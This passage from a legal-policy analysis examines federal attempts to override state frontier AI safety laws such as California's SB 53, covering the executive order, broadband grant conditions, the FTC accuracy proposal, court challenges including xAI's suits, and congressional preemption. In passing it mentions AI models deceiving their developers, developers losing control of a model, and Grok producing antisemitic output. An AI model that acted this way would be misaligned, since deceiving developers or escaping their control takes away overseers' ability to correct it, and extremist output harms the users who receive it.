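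The list would not bind any company. Stonebrook, the hypothetical developer with $2 billion in revenue, would still have to file the same reports with California after SB 53 appeared on it. But the order's broadband conditions apply to states whose laws are on the list, and the FCC's 90-day deadline starts when the Commerce Department publishes it. If the list had appeared on time, the FCC would have had to open its proceeding by 9 June. The Task Force, however, can sue over a law that the department has not identified.

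Whether SB 53 belongs on such a list is debatable. It does not require a company's models to give particular answers, so it could hardly count as a law that makes models alter truthful outputs. It fits the disclosure category better, but only if a duty to publish risk assessments violates the First Amendment, which the courts would have to decide. Naming SB 53 would also have put the department in a dispute over a law that Anthropic supported and that OpenAI later asked California to strengthen.

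Axios described the agencies' assignments as tough and the timeline as tight, since the agencies had to develop novel policies that would survive in court. This may explain some of the delay. A White House official promised more progress in the following months.

### Broadband money

The order's main financial threat concerns the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress created to extend high-speed internet to places without it. About $21 billion was left over, partly because the Trump administration had changed the programme's rules to make projects cheaper. States had hoped to spend these "non-deployment" funds on other purposes.

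The order told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, to issue a notice by 11 March. The notice had to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". That qualification matters because Congress appropriated the money, and an agency can add only the conditions that the statute permits. The order linked AI laws to broadband on the grounds that fragmented AI rules would hold back applications that need fast networks. The connection is rather distant, since a duty to report that a model has deceived its developer, for example, has no obvious effect on the cost of laying cable in rural California.

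NTIA postponed the notice on 6 March. Its administrator, Arielle Roth, said the agency needed more time to review comments and finalise its approach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*. StateScoop attributed the delay to unusually high interest in how states could use the $21 billion. Neither explanation suggests that the agency was withholding the money to punish particular states for their AI laws, and states that had not regulated AI went without it too.

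The administration also sent mixed signals about whether it would carry out the threat. Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate committee in February that states would get to keep and use the money. Roth wanted them to spend some of it on modernising emergency call centres. Neither official explained how the department would apply the condition on AI laws.

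NTIA finally issued a policy notice on 3 September. The notice directed some of the remaining money to homes and businesses that still lacked service but had been left out of the previous year's bidding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). The next day, the agency said more guidance would not come right away. State officials had mixed feelings about the notice, though they were glad to cover more locations.

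In November 2026, California accepted federal conditions on its broadband money under protest. It is unclear whether the conditions cover AI laws or only internet regulation, but SB 53 remained in force. That same month, Newsom's administration recommended adding compulsory testing and emergency shutdown powers to California's rules, which suggests that the state had not agreed to give up regulating frontier developers.

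Even if NTIA applied the condition to SB 53, companies would still have to obey the law and file the reports it requires. California would lose money, and its legislature would have to decide whether the law was worth the cost. The condition puts pressure on legislators, especially in smaller states with large rural areas and no frontier law yet.

### Grants in exchange for non-enforcement

A less prominent clause of the order could affect companies more directly. It requires every federal agency to assess its discretionary grants (those it has some freedom to award) and decide whether it may deny them to states with conflicting AI laws. A state that already has such a law could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the grant.

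If California agreed not to enforce SB 53 in return for a three-year research grant, Stonebrook would still have a legal duty to publish and follow a safety framework, but the state attorney general could not seek a penalty if it didn't. An employee dismissed for reporting a danger could probably still sue the company, because SB 53 gives that right to the employee, not the state. The attorney general could start enforcing the law again when the grant ended.

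This would come close to suspending a frontier duty without a court ruling or an act of Congress. But the state would have to consent, and each agency would need authority for the condition under the statute that authorizes its grant. No state is publicly known to have signed such an agreement over a frontier law.

### The Federal Trade Commission's accuracy theory

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The order required the FTC's chairman to explain when Section 5 preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The commission missed the March deadline too. It released a proposed policy statement on 1 July, after a 2–0 vote, and invited comments until the end of the month. The Federal Register's entry for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial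 Intelligence Systems* (2026) still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and the commission does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

To prove deception, the FTC must show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out how the proposal applies this test to AI:

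1. AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to do what users ask as faithfully and accurately as they can.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect a system not to pursue hidden ideological aims.
3. A company that secretly steers outputs towards such an aim misleads them.
4. A company cannot defend the deception by showing that it was trying to comply with a state law.
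5. If a state law requires conduct that violates Section 5, federal law preempts it to that extent.

The FTC's proposal concerns deliberate design choices. One of its examples is a company that secretly trains a model to alter its factual answers to correct what it regards as historical injustices. Ordinary errors caused by technical limitations, such as an invented court case, do not count as deception under the proposal, though a developer could still mislead customers about how often they happen.

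A company can avoid liability by telling users what its system aims to do. The disclosure has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what they expect, so a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. A company might undo a clear disclosure by later advertising that its system gives the best possible answers.

#### Colorado as the test case

Colorado's original AI law imposed broad duties on companies to prevent discriminatory outcomes, including some that arose from a customer's foreseeable use of a system. In May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, the state replaced it with a lighter, disclosure-based one. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) notes that the FTC suggested even the new version might be preempted. The FTC (2026) said Colorado's act appeared to "coerce companies into altering the output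 of their AI models".

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might worry about liability in Colorado and adjust its rankings to reduce differences between demographic groups. If employers believe that the rankings reflect only the criteria they entered, the FTC could argue that the company has deceived them. If the company explains the adjustment clearly, employers have not been deceived, and the company can obey both Colorado law and Section 5.

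The disclosure option therefore weakens the argument for conflict preemption. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC might argue instead that Colorado's law obstructs the federal one, because it pushes companies towards changes that are hard to disclose fully. But the FTC would then have to show that Congress meant a general ban on deception to override state discrimination law, and that the new Colorado law requires such changes. The Colorado law requires developers to supply documentation and deployers to notify consumers, and it divides responsibility for discrimination that state law already prohibits.

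#### Objections from two directions

Three digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), asked the commission to withdraw the proposal. Their joint filing, *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), argues that a policy statement cannot preempt state law because it creates no legal duties. It only tells the public how an agency reads the law and plans to enforce it. In *Geier*, the airbag case, the Department of Transportation had issued a binding regulation under authority from Congress. The FTC has issued no such regulation here, and the groups doubt that Congress has authorised it to set national standards for what AI systems produce.

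They rely partly on an earlier dispute over internet regulation. In 2005 the FCC adopted a policy statement on internet freedoms and said it was not making rules. Three years later it tried to enforce those principles against Comcast, a cable company that had interfered with customers' file-sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010, writing that "Policy statements are just that—statements of policy."

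The groups also dispute the FTC's account of what consumers expect. A developer has to make choices when it turns a raw language model into a useful product, such as which answers human raters should prefer and which requests the model should refuse. There is no neutral version to compare the result with. The FTC cited no survey or complaint data for its claim about expectations. In its footnotes, it quotes xAI advertising Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic describing Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure", which suggests that companies openly promise different things.

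This seems to be the proposal's weakest point. In its earlier AI cases, the FTC challenged specific claims about what a product could do, such as the claim that a chatbot could replace a lawyer. A judge can compare a claim like that with the product's performance, but would find it much harder to decide whether a general-purpose model gives the "best" answer to a political question.

Opposition also came from supporters of federal preemption. Purnell and Thierer (2026), writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* that state laws are creating a costly patchwork and that Colorado had gone too far. They warned of a "Sacramento effect", in which a large state's rules become national ones because companies cannot build a separate model for each state. But they wanted Congress to solve the problem. They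 argued that to enforce the FTC's theory, officials would have to compare a company's stated ideology with its code and its model's answers, which would put the government in charge of judging speech.

Purnell and Thierer compared AI models to video games, which can promote political values without a warning on the box. They also feared that a future administration would use the same power against different views. Their comparison has limits, because people rely on chatbots, but not games, for factual answers. Still, a group that supports state regulation and one that largely opposes it both concluded that the FTC should not police the ideology of AI outputs.

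The proposal could still influence companies even if no court upheld it. An FTC investigation is expensive, and a developer might change its model to avoid one. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the administration would choose its targets politically. They point out that the administration took no action against xAI after Grok produced antisemitic and other extreme material, but ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

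#### Why the theory barely touches frontier safety

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do not require models to give particular answers. The three groups note that a transparency law requires more accurate information and that audits can reveal whether a product works as advertised. A truthful account of a company's risk assessments is unlikely to deceive its customers.

Refusals may be an exception. Suppose Stonebrook promises in its safety framework that its model will not help users make biological weapons. SB 53 requires Stonebrook to keep that promise, so the law indirectly affects what the model will answer. But an open refusal does not misrepresent any facts, and the published framework discloses the policy. The FTC's theory would fit better if Stonebrook secretly trained the model to give false instructions to anyone who asked about pathogens, but none of the state laws requires that.

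Section 5 and the frontier laws overlap more than they conflict. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and Section 5 prohibits misleading statements to consumers about any product. A developer that advertised safety tests it had never run could violate both.

### The FCC's unopened proceeding

The part of the order most clearly aimed at disclosure requires the FCC to open a proceeding on a possible national rule for what AI developers report and disclose. The rule would override any conflicting state law. It could replace state requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, which make up most of what the frontier laws require.

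The FCC's 90-day deadline for opening the proceeding depends on the Commerce Department's list. The FCC does not appear to have opened it, and its spokespeople did not respond when Axios asked about it in April. Even if it opens one, the order only asks the commission to decide whether to adopt a standard, so it could take comments for a year and then decline.

The FCC would also need authority from Congress. In a 1986 case against the FCC, the Supreme Court held that an agency "literally has no power to act" against state law unless Congress has given it some. The order cites statutes for the Commerce Department's list, the broadband conditions and the FTC statement, but none for the FCC. The commission regulates communications by wire, radio, satellite and cable. An AI model is software that people often use over the internet, which does not obviously give the FCC power over its training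 and safety tests.

If the FCC overcame these obstacles, the result would depend on how much its standard required. A rule requiring developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours could satisfy the federal-equivalence clauses in California and New York, and companies would still have to report incidents. A rule requiring only a short published description of each model, combined with preemption of anything stricter, would remove most of the state duties. The order's preference for a minimal burden makes the second outcome more likely, though the order does not specify what the standard should contain.

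### Pressure on state legislators

The White House has also tried to stop state laws before they pass. In early 2026 it opposed an AI transparency bill in Utah, where Republicans control the government. Axios reported in April that the White House was intervening in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked, and described the White House's calls to legislators as an "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole approach" in place of a federal policy.

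This kind of pressure is useful to the administration because it needs no statute, courts cannot easily review it, and it works before companies have any duty to comply with. A legislator from the president's party may also care more about the White House's opinion than about a lawsuit that might never come. Utah has not joined the three states with frontier laws, but how much the White House contributed to that is hard to know, because most state bills fail anyway and legislators may have had their own doubts.

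The same approach has less influence over Democratic governors, and every state with a frontier law has one. Party is only part of the explanation, since the Illinois bill also had Republican sponsors and nobody in the Illinois House voted against it, after the White House had spent months campaigning against state AI laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning six months earlier.

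### Has any frontier duty been suspended?

As of early December 2026, none of the order's measures is known to have suspended any frontier safety duty. Every duty in SB 53 still applies, and the New York and Illinois laws are still due to take effect in January. A company that stopped complying because it expected the federal government to win would have no protection if a state attorney general sued it.

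New York weakened its RAISE Act in March by dropping the ban on unreasonably risky models. This is the closest the federal effort has come to a success, but there is little evidence that the order caused it. Hochul had already wanted the act to match California's law more closely, and the amended act came with a new regulator, which hardly fits the order's purpose.

The order may have deterred states in less visible ways. A legislature might drop a bill for fear of losing broadband money, even though the Commerce Department has not said which laws would put that money at risk. Companies also face some uncertainty about which rules will last, and a developer might hesitate to build a large compliance team for duties that a court could strike down next year. Large frontier developers have less reason to hesitate than most, because they already produce much of what the state laws require and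 their voluntary policies would remain even if the laws were struck down.

The delays have also weakened the administration's bargaining position. While the list is unpublished, every state with an AI law can worry about being on it, but that worry fades as deadlines pass without consequences. California, New York and Illinois all strengthened their oversight or proposed to do so after March 2026, when most of the order's measures were due.

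Of the remaining options, a lawsuit is the most likely to suspend a state's frontier AI duties without the state's consent or a new act of Congress. It is also the option the administration controls least, because a judge would have to find that a disclosure law violates the Constitution.

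## What the Constitution allows: challenges to state AI laws in court

Congress has set no comparable duties that could preempt the state frontier AI laws, so a challenger would have to rely mainly on the Constitution. The most likely grounds are the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state interference with interstate trade, and the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak.

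No company or federal agency is publicly known to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The best guides to how such a suit would go are xAI's two cases against other state AI laws and a November 2026 ruling on California's climate disclosure laws.

### When an agency's rule can override state law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, not a law, so the Supremacy Clause does not put it above state law. Bullock (2025) notes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the December 2025 order contains no claim that it preempts state laws.

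An agency's regulation can override state law if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject, expressly or by implication, and the agency has used that authority to issue a binding rule. The airbag regulation in *Geier* met both conditions. An AI rule from the FCC would probably fail the first, since the commission has never before claimed significant power over AI development.

Recent Supreme Court decisions make it harder for an agency to claim new powers under an old statute. Until 2024, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. They now decide for themselves what the law means, and they expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency settles a question of vast economic and political importance. Bullock reports that Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who supports preemption, studied the FCC's options and concluded that the agency was "highly unlikely"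 to succeed.

The Commerce Department may have a better claim to some authority. Under President Biden, its Bureau of Industry and Security tried to make frontier developers report to it under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry. But a federal reporting rule would not automatically displace a state one, because a company can usually report to both governments.

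### What the pork case changed

The Supreme Court has inferred the dormant Commerce Clause from Congress's power over interstate trade. Challengers have traditionally used three tests:

- Discrimination: a law that favours local businesses over out-of-state competitors is almost always invalid.
- Extraterritorial reach: a law may be invalid if it controls business that takes place wholly outside the state.
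- Balancing: under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats everyone alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state instead of at its existing plant in California. The state wanted buyers to know that the grower's high-quality melons came from Arizona. The Court found this reason too weak to justify making the company build a second packing plant.

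*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakened the second test and left the third in doubt. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers there would pay most of the cost of new barns. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate, but argued that it was invalid because in practice it controlled farming outside California.

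The Court rejected that argument. It said that its older extraterritoriality cases concerned laws designed to protect local businesses, and that many ordinary state laws affect conduct elsewhere. It did not decide whether a state could directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state.

The justices split over *Pike*. Three thought judges cannot weigh a moral interest in animal welfare against a cost in dollars. The other six were willing to keep some form of balancing, but two of them found that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, so the producers lost five to four.

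Bullock reads *Ross* to mean that state laws generally survive unless they purposely discriminate against out-of-state businesses. This is a reasonable prediction for most cases, but challengers can still bring *Pike* claims, and a future Court might be more receptive to them.

### A safety framework under the Commerce Clause

Suppose Stonebrook, the hypothetical developer with $2 billion in revenue, trains its models in Texas and sells them in California. It sues to escape the duty to publish and follow a safety framework.

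Stonebrook would have little chance of proving discrimination. SB 53 applies the same thresholds to every company, and many of the developers it covers are based in California. The claim would be slightly stronger against New York or Illinois, because most of the companies affected by their laws are based in other states. But in *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a law that fell entirely on out-of-state oil companies, because Maryland had not given local competitors an advantage over them.

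Stonebrook could challenge SB 53's extraterritorial reach by arguing that California is supervising a laboratory in Texas. The company's framework covers how it tests and secures a model before any Californian can use it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if staff in Texas depart from the framework. California would answer that *Ross* allowed it to set conditions for barns in other states, and that SB 53 is milder because the company writes its own rules. California should win this argument against a company that sells in the state.

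The Illinois law may be more exposed because its reporting duty has no express geographic limit. A developer with no customers, staff or computers in Illinois could argue that it had no connection to the state, but few frontier developers could truthfully make that claim. A court could also avoid the problem by reading a geographic limit into the act.

The *Pike* test gives Stonebrook its best chance. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that proposals such as the RAISE Act are unlikely to provide the large safety benefits claimed for them. Stonebrook could add that a framework does not make a model safe, that no catastrophe has yet shown the need for one, and that the cost grows as each state adds its own version.

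Bullock replies that the first of these points is a policy judgement, which *Ross* leaves to voters and legislators, and that *Pike* itself distinguished the melon rule from safety legislation. But the Court can still strike down safety laws, as it did in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959) with an Illinois rule that required curved mudguards on trucks. Arkansas required straight ones, so a driver could not legally cross both states without stopping to change them.

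The frontier laws create no such conflict, because one framework can satisfy all three. The largest developers had published one before any state required it, so the duty adds little burden, and a court would probably uphold it. A limit on computing power, like the one proposed in California's SB 27, would be easier to challenge because its effects would be hard to confine to one state.

### How much a state can make a company say

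The First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that forbid it. Much depends on how closely a court examines the law, and there are three main levels of scrutiny:

- *Zauderer* review: in 1985 the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised a no-win, no-fee service to disclose that clients might still owe court costs. A state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information if this is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.
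- Intermediate scrutiny: under *Central Hudson* (1980), a rule on commercial speech must directly advance a substantial interest and must not be more extensive than necessary.
- Strict scrutiny: outside commercial speech, the state usually needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. Few laws pass.

States therefore want courts to treat a disclosure as commercial speech, and companies want the opposite. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the owner of the social network X challenged a California law that required large platforms to report whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the law probably compelled noncommercial speech and failed strict scrutiny.

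The court accepted that a platform's existing terms of service might be commercial speech, but it objected to making the company express a view on which controversial content deserved moderation. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief supporting California in one of the xAI cases, relies on this distinction between a company's policies and its opinions about them.

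The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction on 9 November 2026 in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 would require companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as SB 53, to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. According to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court estimated that SB 253 covered 1,971 companies and SB 261 covered 2,675.

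The Ninth Circuit let California collect data on emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys. It treated these reports as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether *Zauderer* might apply instead. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the judges credited studies finding that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. The judges also compared emissions figures to "product warnings in capital markets".

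The court found that the rest probably violated the First Amendment. Reports on emissions by suppliers and customers concerned other people's conduct and rested partly on estimates. The climate risk reports required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their business strategy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court regarded these predictions and judgements as subjective opinions on a politically contested subject.

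The decision is preliminary and the panel was divided, so a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could still change it. The trial court must also decide whether the valid part of SB 253 can stand without the invalid part. If it can't, California could lose the emissions reports as well.

### Facts, opinions and confidential reports

The frontier laws combine several types of disclosure, and a court could uphold some and strike down others.

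| Type of disclosure | Examples in the frontier laws | Closest precedent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the company's product or conduct | Release date, intended uses, involvement of outside evaluators | Emissions data in *Sanchez* | Probably valid |
| The company's opinions about risk | Conclusions about catastrophic risk, reasons for weakening a framework | Climate risk reports in *Sanchez*; *X Corp.* | Uncertain |
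| Confidential reports to an agency | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Drug price reports in *Stolfi* | Probably valid |

A safety framework contains both facts and opinions. "We test every model for its ability to help make nerve agents before release" describes a practice that an outsider with access could check, while "Our safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level" is a judgement. A transparency report might also contain both, such as a model's test score and the developer's view of what the score means.

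The best argument for a company compares SB 53 with the climate risk law. Both require a large business to assess uncertain future harm under headings that the state has chosen, and experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. SB 53 also requires developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks, which resembles the wording that caused trouble in *X Corp.*

California would answer that a developer is describing dangers from its own product, as a drug manufacturer does on a label. The climate law, by contrast, required companies to speculate about how the world might change. SB 53 also lets developers reach their own conclusions. A developer that considers catastrophic risk negligible can publish that view, provided it is honest and explains how it reached that view.

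This answer is good but might not be enough. If a court applied strict scrutiny, California could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths. Narrow tailoring would be harder to show, because the company could propose confidential reports to the state as a less restrictive alternative, and SB 53 already uses them for risks from internal use. In *Sanchez* the court suggested that California could regulate emissions directly. The equivalent here would be binding safety standards for AI models, so a company that won on free speech grounds might end up facing stricter regulation.

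Even intermediate scrutiny would require some evidence that disclosure works. California had studies on emissions reporting, but SB 53 is less than a year old, and nobody has measured its effect on safety. The state could point to OpenAI's missing risk tiers, which outsiders found by comparing the company's framework with its releases.

Requirements to file confidential reports are easier to defend, since they don't make a company address the public. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that made drug companies report price information to a state agency. The agency published whatever was not a trade secret, so the law went further than the confidential reporting duties in SB 53. The drug companies' application to the Supreme Court was still pending in July 2026, according to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology.

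### xAI against California

The first appeal over an AI transparency law concerns California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers who offer generative AI systems to Californians to post a summary of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected it. The law has no revenue or computing threshold.

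xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on 29 December 2025. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company made three constitutional claims: that the law compels speech, that it takes trade secrets without compensation, and that it is too vague to follow.

In March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI had not identified its trade secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals." Bernal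 also found that the law was probably not too vague.

xAI came closest on free speech. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. In an extract published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, he found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but not the likelihood it needed for an injunction. He observed that consumer curiosity alone does not usually justify compelled speech, though California might prove that it had other interests. The frontier laws have an advantage here, because their stated purpose is to prevent deaths and large-scale damage.

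On appeal, xAI argues that commercial speech means only speech that proposes a sale, and that the company would never choose to publish these summaries. It also compares AB 2013 to the moderation law in *X Corp.* and tries to distinguish *Stolfi* as a case about reports to government. That last argument could help states defend confidential reporting laws, even if it helped xAI defeat a public disclosure requirement.

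Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and 28 scholars and civil society groups replied that a training data summary is like a list of ingredients. Food companies may not want to disclose saturated fat either, but courts still treat the label as commercial speech. The scholars and groups noted that xAI's own lawyers had compared data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also supported California (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Its support carries some weight because the institute exists to defend free speech.

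The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November, nine days after *Sanchez*. The *Sanchez* ruling should help California, because a company's sources of data are past facts about its own product. But AB 2013 also requires developers to explain how their data serves a system's purpose, and that explanation is less purely factual. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers must still publish their summaries, according to Popular AI.

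Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad victory for xAI could threaten California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The danger is greatest for SB 53, since a Ninth Circuit decision does not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. The court's reasoning will also matter more than the result. If it applied strict scrutiny to all AI disclosures, even requirements to disclose basic facts about a model would be at risk. A ruling on trade secrets would do less damage to SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets.

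Even if the court upheld AB 2013 on the narrow ground that information about training data is factual, a frontier developer could still challenge the duty to publish its opinions about risk.

### xAI against Colorado

xAI's second case concerned SB 24-205, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. It required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, list four claims: compelled speech and other First Amendment violations, interference with interstate commerce, vagueness, and denial of equal protection.

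The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April but took up only equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified unequal treatment by a state. It argued that the law held companies liable for unequal outcomes and so pushed them to adjust a model's results by race, sex or religion. It also argued that the law openly permitted discrimination, because it exempted systems used only to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

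Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had reservations about the law himself. After the federal government intervened, he agreed not to enforce it against xAI until the court ruled on an injunction request that xAI would file after the state finished writing its regulations. In May the legislature replaced the law with a lighter one based on disclosure, so the original duties never took effect.

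No court is known to have ruled on any of the constitutional claims. A challenge to a repealed law normally becomes moot, leaving nothing for a judge to decide, so xAI would have to challenge the replacement law to get a ruling. The lawsuit probably added pressure for repeal, but it was not the only cause. Weiser and Governor Jared Polis had criticised the law before xAI sued, and legislators had already postponed it while they tried to agree on changes.

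The federal argument does not apply to the frontier laws. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do not make companies liable for unequal outcomes or exempt programmes that promote diversity. They require Stonebrook, for example, to disclose how it manages the risk of a biological attack, and that disclosure involves no choice between racial groups or between men and women.

The government may also have chosen its claim for a procedural reason. A federal civil rights statute lets the attorney general join important private lawsuits that allege unequal treatment by race, sex, religion or national origin. The statute would not help the department join a suit over a safety framework. The government's silence on interstate commerce is therefore only weak evidence that it doubts that argument.

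A company could use the same tactic against a frontier AI law by suing shortly before it takes effect. The federal government can support the suit, and a state with doubts about its own law may back down before a judge rules. California, New York and Illinois seem less likely to back down, since their governors signed the frontier laws recently and California and New York are considering stricter ones.

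### Why the frontier laws remain untested

The companies with the best grounds to sue over the frontier laws have little reason to do so. They already publish much of what the laws require. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen it. A developer that sued to keep its safety assessments secret would have to explain this to customers and investors. Even xAI, which sued over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, has a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework dated the next day.

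The Justice Department could sue on its own, but the right to free speech belongs to the developer, and a court might question whether the government can assert it on the developer's behalf. On preemption, Bullock argues that if existing federal regulations displaced a costly state law, the affected companies could have challenged it themselves.

This could change in 2027, once all three laws are in force. The first large penalty under any of them would give a company a stronger reason to challenge the law in court. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology quoted in Transformer, fears that repeated requests for injunctions could cause disclosure laws to go in and out of force unpredictably. A developer that won even a temporary injunction could release several models before the case ended.

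### Conditions on broadband money

The federal government can also pressure a state by withholding grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. It held that a condition must serve the general welfare, be clear to the states, relate to the purpose of the spending, and not require the state to violate the Constitution. The financial pressure also must not amount to compulsion.

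In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found for the first time that a federal funding condition compelled states. Congress had threatened to take away all of a state's Medicaid money, more than 10 percent of an average state's budget, if it refused to expand the programme. In the earlier South Dakota case, the state had stood to lose less than half of 1 percent of its budget.

The December 2025 order puts about $21 billion in leftover broadband money at risk. An equal split among the 56 states and territories in the programme would give each $375 million, or roughly 0.1 percent of California's annual budget. The actual shares differ, but even one several times larger would be a far smaller share of the state's budget than the amount at stake in *Sebelius*. Bullock thinks states could plausibly argue that the condition is coercive. For a state as rich as California, this looks like the weakest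 of their arguments.

States have better arguments about notice and purpose. Congress created the programme in 2021, and states learned their allocations in 2023 with no warning that an AI law might cost them money. States could also challenge the order's weak connection between AI rules and broadband.

The most serious problem is authority, because the broadband condition comes from a presidential order, whereas Congress itself wrote the condition in *Dole* into law. A federal court in Rhode Island decided a similar case in November 2025, after the Department of Transportation required states to help enforce immigration law in return for transport grants. The court found that the department had exceeded its statutory powers, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's limits on spending conditions.

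The broadband statute gives the government more protection than it had in that case. It exempts decisions about the programme from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which courts usually overturn arbitrary agency action, and bars courts from overturning those decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to persuade a judge that these limits do not apply when an agency acts outside the statute altogether. Courts sometimes accept that argument, but the exception is narrow.

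Other grants would need separate analysis. Federal agencies award state and local governments more than $250 billion a year in discretionary grants, and some statutes give agencies much more freedom than others. A state might also give in without a ruling, because a lawsuit could delay its money for years even if the state eventually won.

Congress could remove the problem of authority by writing the condition into a statute. The final drafts of the 2025 moratorium did this by offering states a share of $500 million in new broadband money and putting existing funds at risk only for states that accepted the new money.

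## What Congress has proposed: from a ban on state laws to a federal standard

Congress could displace the state frontier laws far more easily than the president can. A federal statute overriding them would bind the states as soon as it took effect, and courts would mostly have to decide which state laws it covered. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to remove state duties without creating federal ones. Two bipartisan House proposals from the summer of 2026 would instead replace the state duties with federal audits and incident reports.

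### How a preemption clause works

A preemption clause specifies which state laws a federal statute overrides, and a few words can greatly change its reach. A clause covering the development of AI models would block a state from requiring tests before release, but the state could still forbid landlords from using the finished model to screen tenants. A clause covering AI systems in general would block both rules.

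A clause blocking state laws may come with or without federal duties to replace them. California requires companies to report incidents such as losing control of a model. If Congress blocked that requirement without creating a federal one, companies would not have to report them to anyone.

Some preemption clauses expire after a set number of years. A blocked state law stays on the books, so the state could ordinarily enforce it again once the clause expired.

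Most proposals also exempt laws of general applicability, such as fraud and negligence law, which apply whether or not someone uses AI. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, so such an exemption would probably let it continue even if Congress displaced SB 53.

### The ten-year moratorium

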